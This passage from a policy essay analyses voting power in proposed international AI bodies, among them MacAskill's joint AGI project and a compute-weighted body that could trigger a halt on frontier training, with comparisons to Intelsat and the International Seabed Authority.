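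Votes would be allocated by equity, and most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States would be a dictator. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes. The United States could veto these decisions but would need another 14.7 percentage points to pass them. The other founding members could barely supply those votes if all eight agreed.

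MacAskill gives the United States a majority because he thinks it would not accept less. The aim of the higher requirement for major decisions is to limit its power. But companies would not have votes, and if the project counted only equity that does, the American share could pass two thirds:

| Equity without votes | Voting equity | US share of votes | US position at two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
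| none | 100 | 52% | veto player |
| 10 points for rule-following countries | 90 | 57.8% | veto player |
| 23 points held by companies | 77 | 67.5% | dictator |
| both | 67 | 77.6% | dictator |

The second and last rows matter because the proposal reserves the 10 points for countries outside the project that keep its rules, and it is unclear whether those countries would vote. The United States holds two thirds of the votes once 22 points carry no vote. If those countries cannot vote, companies need to buy only 12 of the 23 points on sale to bring the total to 22.

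The same thing could happen before any company buys equity. The project would sell the 23 points in stages. If the rule-following countries had votes, the voting total would be 77 until the first sale. If a country then bought a single point, the American share would be 52/78, exactly two thirds, and the United States would remain a dictator only if the rule required "at least" two thirds rather than "more than" two thirds.

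The main proposal would prevent this by also requiring two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to approve major decisions. The United States would therefore need the support of five of the other eight. It would keep its veto with 67.5% of the votes, but any four of the other founders could also block a decision together. Countries outside the founding group would be dummies, because the United States could meet the voting requirement without them.

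However, the draft treaty in the appendix leaves out the founding-member requirement, so decisions need only two thirds of the votes. If a government adopted that text and companies bought the 23 points, the United States could decide alone which lab builds the AI, when to deploy it and how to enforce the agreement, and it could also amend the treaty.

Keeping non-voting equity in the total would prevent the United States from being a dictator, but could make decisions very hard to pass. If neither the companies nor the rule-following countries voted, the United States and the other founders would have 67 points and need 66.7. Any founder with more than a third of a point would then have a veto. Such a founder could therefore be a veto player or a dummy, depending on whether the treaty includes non-voting equity in the total.

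Intelsat's 1964 margin rule would deal with the problem more simply. If major decisions needed 12.5 points more than the largest member's vote, the United States would need partners whether it had 52% or 67.5%. It would keep its veto in both cases.

The list of major decisions does not include pausing training, so the United States could probably start or prevent a pause alone by ordinary vote. Members would need a two-thirds majority to agree a scaling policy, which could set conditions for a pause, but the draft has no special vote on whether AI has met those conditions. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AI has become AGI, but MacAskill does not specify who would appoint the experts. Members would have up to five years from that decision to agree permanent arrangements, or less if 2045 came first.

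The other founders would have some physical control. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and its data centres would have kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could access. If any member could use the switches alone, it would be a passer on a halt, able to force one regardless of its votes.

In a footnote to Forethought's version on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill acknowledges that the United States might not accept this. He suggests each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. The other founders could then reduce the project's computing power without a vote, but the United States could continue training on its own chips. He has also become more hesitant about the whole project, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to work out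 how to make AI pursue its intended goals.

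## Removing a dominant member's position, and what it costs

Intelsat's first rules stopped the United States from making important decisions alone but left it with a veto, which the permanent rules then removed. The drafters of a trigger body could aim for either result by capping each member's votes, giving every member the same number of votes on top of its compute-based votes, or weighting votes by the square root of compute. They could also keep the weights and tie the quota to the largest member's share.

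In the reference distribution, the United States has 72% of the votes, China 10% and the other three members 8%, 6% and 4%. At a two-thirds quota, the United States stops being a dictator once it loses just over 5 percentage points. It keeps its veto until it has lost almost 39 points, because the others need two thirds of the votes to act without it.

### Capping a member's votes

A cap limits the share of votes any member can hold. It ends a veto only if it is no higher than 1 − q, where q is the quota. The highest cap that works is 40% at a quota of 60%, 33.3% at two thirds, 25% at 75% and 15% at 85%.

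With five members, a 15% cap is impossible because together they could hold only 75% of the votes. Five shares that add up to 100% average 20%, so at least one member must hold 20% or more, which gives it a veto at any quota above 80%. An 85% quota with no veto player requires at least seven members, and with exactly seven, their votes must be almost equal.

The treaty must also specify who gets the votes above the cap. If it follows Intelsat, with a cap of 40% and the excess shared equally, each of the other four members gets 8 of the 32 surplus points. The weights become 40, 18, 16, 14 and 12. With a two-thirds threshold, the United States is no longer a dictator, but it still has a veto because the others hold only 60%. It needs two partners to pass a vote, and any pair is enough except Members 4 and 5, who bring the total to only 66%.

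Sharing the excess in proportion to compute would not change the American position, because the others would still hold 60%. China would have 21.4% instead of 18%, and Member 5 would have 8.6% instead of 12%.

Cancelling the excess votes works badly. If the United States keeps 40 votes and nobody gets the other 32, the total falls to 68 and the American share is 58.8%, well above the cap. If the quota stays at two thirds of the original 100 votes, a halt needs 66.7 of the remaining 68, and every member has a veto.

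A cap of one third ends the American veto at a two-thirds quota only if the treaty requires "at least" two thirds. The other four members have exactly two thirds between them, so under that wording they can start a halt without the United States if they all agree. The United States can still block a halt with any one partner.

With a cap, errors in the compute estimates hardly matter. The United States ends up with a third of the votes whether its share of compute is 64%, 72% or 85%. But a cap is easy to evade if a government can control two seats. Two members with 36% each are both below a 40% cap, and together they have the original 72%.

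### Equal votes for every member

A treaty could also set aside part of the votes for equal division among the members, and divide only the rest by compute. If a fraction b of all votes is equal votes, a member with a share s of the compute in a body of n members has a voting share of

b/n + (1 − b) × s

Forethought notes that equal votes make up about 5% of the total at the International Monetary Fund. The same fraction in a five-member trigger body would give the United States 1% from equal votes and 68.4% from its compute share. Its total of 69.4% would still make it a dictator at a two-thirds threshold. The table shows how large the fraction must be to change its position.

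| American share falls to | Result | Equal votes needed, 5 members | Equal votes needed, 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| just below two thirds | no dictator at two thirds | 10% | 8% |
| just below half | neither position under a simple majority | 42% | 31% |
| one third | no American veto at two thirds | 74% | 55% |

Splitting a modest fraction of the votes equally among members is enough to end dictatorship under a two-thirds threshold, but splitting enough to end the veto removes most of the link between compute and votes. If five members split 74% of the votes equally, China has 17.4% of all votes and Member 5 has 15.9%, although China has two and a half times as much compute.

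A larger membership reduces the required fraction of equal votes, because the United States receives a smaller share of them. It also shifts votes to states with no AI compute. If 45 such states joined the five members of the reference distribution, they would hold almost half of all votes when 55% are shared equally. That may be fair if a missed trigger would endanger everyone, but it abandons the idea that members should have a say in proportion to what they would lose from a halt.

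The result also depends on the compute estimate. If the United States has 78% of the compute instead of 72%, the five-member rule that divides 74% of the votes equally gives it about 35% of all votes and restores its veto.

### Weighting by the square root of compute

Taking square roots shrinks large differences between members. The roots of 72, 10, 8, 6 and 4 are about 8.49, 3.16, 2.83, 2.45 and 2, which add up to 18.93. The United States therefore has 44.8% of the votes, China 16.7%, and the others 14.9%, 12.9% and 10.6%.

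With a two-thirds threshold, the United States is no longer a dictator but keeps its veto, because the other four members together hold only 55.2% of the vote. It can start a halt with the support of any two of them. Under a simple majority, it is not a dictator and has no veto, although the other four must all agree to pass a halt it opposes.

The best-known argument for square roots comes from the mathematician Lionel Penrose. In his model, as Napel explains, the citizens of each country vote on an issue, and a delegate then casts the country's votes for the winning side. If all citizens vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, the chance that one citizen decides the national result falls with the square root of the population. The delegates' voting power must therefore rise with the square root of population to give all citizens equal influence. Chips don't vote, so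 this reasoning doesn't carry over to compute. A trigger body would be using square roots only because they make the voting weights less unequal.

Any other exponent below 1 would also flatten the distribution of votes. The IMF's formula for members' subscriptions uses 0.95, according to Forethought. Applied to compute, that exponent gives the United States 69.6% of the votes, which still makes it a dictator under a two-thirds threshold. The exponent has to fall below about 0.89 to end the dictatorship, and to about 0.29 to end the veto. Even a cube root leaves the United States with 35.5%, which is enough for a veto.

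Square-root weights are very sensitive to the number of members, so admitting one small state could decide whether the largest member can block a halt. If ten equal states share the 18% that Members 3, 4 and 5 hold in the reference distribution, the American voting share is 33.9% and the United States keeps its veto at a two-thirds threshold. With eleven states, its share falls to 33% and it loses the veto.

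The same arithmetic creates an incentive to move compute abroad. If American companies moved 24 of their country's 72 points to a friendly host state, the two states together would have 53% of the votes, up from 44.8% for the United States alone, and could win a simple-majority vote without other support.

On the other hand, taking square roots reduces the effect of measurement errors. The range of 64 to 78% for the American share of compute becomes about 41 to 49% of the votes, all below half.

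### A quota that moves with the largest share

The last change keeps the weights as they are and sets the quota at the largest member's share plus a margin, as Intelsat did at first. As in Intelsat, the largest member can never decide alone, but it always has a veto if it holds more than half the votes.

In the reference distribution, the United States can win a vote with the support of any one other member if the margin is at most 4 points. If the margin is between 8 and 10 points, China is the only member whose support alone is enough. Above 18 points, China also gains a veto.

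Adding a minimum number of members to the compute-weighted threshold can stop a dictator from passing a motion alone, but it cannot remove a veto, because an extra condition never turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

The table compares the changes that work at a fixed quota, in a body of five.

| Change | US share of votes | Simple majority | Two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | dictator | dictator |
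| 5% equal votes | 69.4% | dictator | dictator |
| 43% equal votes | 49.6% | neither | veto player |
| Square root of compute | 44.8% | neither | veto player |
| Cap of 40% | 40% | neither | veto player |
| Cap of one third | 33.3% | neither | neither |
| 75% equal votes | 33% | neither | neither |

Drafters who want to end the veto can combine a moderate change in the weights with a low quota. Under a simple majority, the veto disappears if votes are weighted by the square root of compute share, if each member's share is capped at 40%, or if 43% of the votes are divided equally. In each case, a halt that the United States opposes needs the support of all four other members. Keeping a two-thirds quota would require much larger changes to the weights.

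### The case for leaving the United States a veto

Removing the veto may be possible on paper and still be a mistake. The main argument for keeping it has three premises:

1. A halt works only if the United States stops its own frontier training.
2. The United States will not join a body that can outvote it.
3. A body without the United States cannot halt frontier training.

If all three are true, a trigger body that could overrule the United States would never get the chance to do so.

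This argument supports a veto, which lets the American government keep its own developers training. Dictatorship would also let it start a halt alone. Any government can already stop its own developers without a treaty, so the only new power would be to stop other countries' developers, and the three premises give no reason to grant that.

With a veto, the United States could block any halt, so it would risk little by joining without a dictator position. This weakens the possible objection that it would refuse to join on those terms, as MacAskill judged it would refuse to join the joint AGI project without a majority. If it insisted on dictatorship as well as a veto, it would be demanding control over its rivals, and they, China above all, would have good reason to refuse.

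### Whether a halt needs American compliance

The United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and the five best-equipped developers, so it could keep advancing frontier AI by itself. This makes the first premise hard to dispute today, though the premise could weaken if chips enforced the rules.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how this might work. Each AI chip would carry a tamper-resistant processor that blocks computations the agreed rules forbid, such as training above a set size without safety checks. The chips would accept new rules only if all, or a large fraction, of the participating states signed them cryptographically, so a state that changed its mind could not rewrite the rules alone. It could start making chips without the processor, but this would take time and give the others warning, and no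 single state has a complete supply chain for frontier chips.

Under such a system, the United States would have to consent to halts when it joined, but not at every later vote. This would take time to achieve, because most chips in use would lack the processor when the scheme began. Aarne and Petrie also see a danger in locking states in, because if one state secretly found a way around the restrictions, the others might take a long time to free their own chips. They think an agreement would probably be more stable if it only verified compliance and each side could leave as soon as the other cheated.

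Enforcement through chips would also make joining a more serious commitment, because a government that cannot easily leave will care more about whether others can outvote it. Weakening the first premise therefore makes the second more plausible.

### Whether the United States would join a body that can outvote it

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block new rules. Without them, a state would be exposed to collusion. The others could slow down a type of chip that it mainly uses, or force a leading AI developer to share its technology. (They put the blocking number at n − k votes when a change needs k of n. Strictly it takes one more, since the others could otherwise reach k exactly.)

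They also suggest that states might accept being outvoted if it were uncertain enough which of them would lose. In a vote on frontier training, the United States would know that it was the state at risk of being outvoted.

The historical evidence is less clear. The United States belongs to the International Energy Agency without a veto, and it stayed in Intelsat after losing one. Forethought gives a counterexample, the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters. Forethought says the United States refused to join after failing to get the weighted votes it wanted.

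The United States declined to sign the Law of the Sea Convention in 1982 because of its rules on seabed mining. Congressional Research Service (2006) lists the decision-making process among the elements the United States found unacceptable, but there were others, including production controls and compulsory transfer of technology. Governments then renegotiated the mining rules, and the United States signed the new agreement on 29 July 1994 without obtaining weighted votes or a veto.

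The 1994 text, published by the United Nations, gives the Authority a Council of 36 members. If they cannot reach consensus, a substantive decision needs two thirds of those present and voting, and fails if a majority of any of four chambers opposes it. One chamber consists of four large consumers or importers of the minerals, with a seat reserved for the state that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect, the United States. The United States would need two of the other three members to block a decision through this chamber, or 12 allies in a full Council to deny it a two-thirds majority.

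The State Department nevertheless told President Clinton that the new procedures gave the United States "adequate influence". In its letter, printed in the US Senate's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1994), the department mentioned one future decision that the country "and a few of its allies can block". George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, later wrote that the Reagan administration would have supported ratification if its position on the seabed had been accepted, according to UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had*.

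But the Senate never gave its consent, and the United States has been only an observer since November 1998. The case shows that an American administration can accept a body that might outvote the United States, but that the country may still not join. Whether a veto would have persuaded the Senate is unknown.

A trigger body could take a middle course, as the seabed bargain did, and let the United States block a halt with help but not alone. If its vote share were capped at one third and the quota were two thirds, it would need one ally to block, instead of the two it needs under the seabed bargain. The United States would find this harder to accept than the seabed bargain, because frontier AI matters much more to its economy and security than seabed mining does.

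How much more it would take depends on how dangerous the American government thinks an unrestrained race would be. In a simple model of two rival blocs, Aarne and Petrie find that a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both in an agreement. They assume each bloc values winning the race at about 1.5 times the existing balance of power, and that breaking out first gives at most a 75% chance of winning.

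A rough calculation shows how a large lead changes that result. Suppose the existing balance is worth 1, winning after breaking out is worth 1.5, and losing or catastrophe is worth nothing. For a state with a 75% chance of winning, breaking out is worth 1.125 before allowing for catastrophe, so a catastrophe risk above about 11% makes it a bad choice. For a state with a 90% chance, it is worth 1.35, and the risk must exceed about 26%. The state with the most compute is therefore the hardest to persuade to give up control.

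### Whether a body without the United States could halt the frontier

The Seabed Authority now faces a powerful outsider, the United States, whose Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act lets companies apply to the US government for rights in international waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, began applying in 2025 for an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit. It expects a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

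In October 2026, The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* reported that firms had sought or obtained American rights to mine parts of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a mineral-rich stretch of the Pacific. Their claims cover about half as much area as the international community has designated for mining there. Some overlap with areas that the International Seabed Authority has already contracted out or is holding in reserve.

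The Authority has had little effect on the American government. Its members reaffirmed its exclusive mandate in July and discussed asking a tribunal for advisory opinions on activity outside the treaty, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reported that the Council again failed to finish its rules for commercial mining at the same session.

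The Authority has more influence over companies that want something from it. A subsidiary of The Metals Company holds one of its exploration contracts and went to an international tribunal to stop the Authority from cancelling it, according to TerraDaily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*. The Council extended the contract in July. But Oceanographic's *Deep sea mining* reports that an investigation into whether the subsidiary broke the rules can go ahead after a tribunal ruling.

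Opposition inside the United States may also slow the companies. Conservation groups have sued the agency handling the application for withholding documents from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Nobody has started commercial mining anywhere yet, though that may be due more to cost and technology than to the law.

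A trigger body without the United States would be in a weaker position than the Authority, because commercial seabed mining has not begun, while American developers are already training frontier models. A halt by the other four members of the reference distribution would cover only 28% of the compute and might simply widen the American lead.

The other members would have some ways to apply pressure. Forethought lists several that countries might use to bring the United States into a joint AGI project, such as withholding chips or the machines that make them, closing their markets to American AI, and forbidding their citizens to work on it. Most of these seem unlikely today, though governments that believed AGI was close might consider them. Cutting off chips would slow the growth of American compute but leave existing data centres running. The third premise is therefore the strongest of the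 three if the halt is immediate, but weaker if members could enforce the halt over several years.

A state outside a treaty can also choose to follow it. Since 1982, the United States has had a policy of following the Law of the Sea Convention on traditional uses of the ocean, such as navigation, without being a party. But the United States chose the parts that suited it, and complying with a halt on frontier training would mean giving up much more.

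### What a veto costs

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that a US veto is necessary for the trigger body to work, not that it is sufficient. The American government could join and then block every halt. The best reason to accept that risk is that the government might be willing to stop if its rivals stopped at the same time, and a vote that binds everyone would assure it that they would.

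If the United States keeps its veto, the halt cannot begin until the American government is ready, whatever the treaty says about the trigger. Aarne and Petrie point out that when every major state must approve a rule, the state that tolerates the most risk sets the level of risk for all of them. In a body that votes on whether to trigger a halt, the state with the veto would also have the most training to stop.

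Members would also depend on whoever governs the United States. One administration signed the seabed agreement in 1994, and another is now speeding up permits outside it. A halt that relied on an understanding with one president could be impossible under the next.

Other states may see little point in joining on those terms. Forethought's review of international organisations links weighted voting to easier recruitment of powerful states, but also to lower compliance and a higher risk that weaker states will be exploited. Aarne and Petrie see the same problem with giving approval rights only to major powers, and suggest letting smaller states approve rules as a bloc. A veto still discourages other states less than dictatorship, which makes their votes worthless.

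China could make the same argument as the United States. It too can train frontier models outside a treaty, and it may not want to join a body in which the United States and its allies can halt Chinese training. A quota above 90% would give China a veto in the reference distribution, but at 91% only 4 of the 32 possible coalitions can start a halt. A treaty could instead name both states as veto players and keep a lower quota for the rest, but each added veto gives one more government the power to block a halt.

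Limiting how long a halt can last might make the United States more willing to give up its veto. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, each set of rules expires after a period such as three months. The chips could then revert to basic rules that allow small computations and most uses other than research and development. Aarne and Petrie think this fallback would make states more willing to accept being outvoted, although major states would still refuse to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

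A trigger body could apply the same idea to votes. If each member's vote were capped at one third and the quota were two thirds, the other four members could start a three-month halt over American objections. Extending the halt would take the same quota without the cap, so the United States could end it by refusing to renew. To keep the United States from extending the halt alone, the renewal quota would have to be the largest member's share plus a margin. The United States would then be a dictator in neither vote and would have a veto only over renewal.
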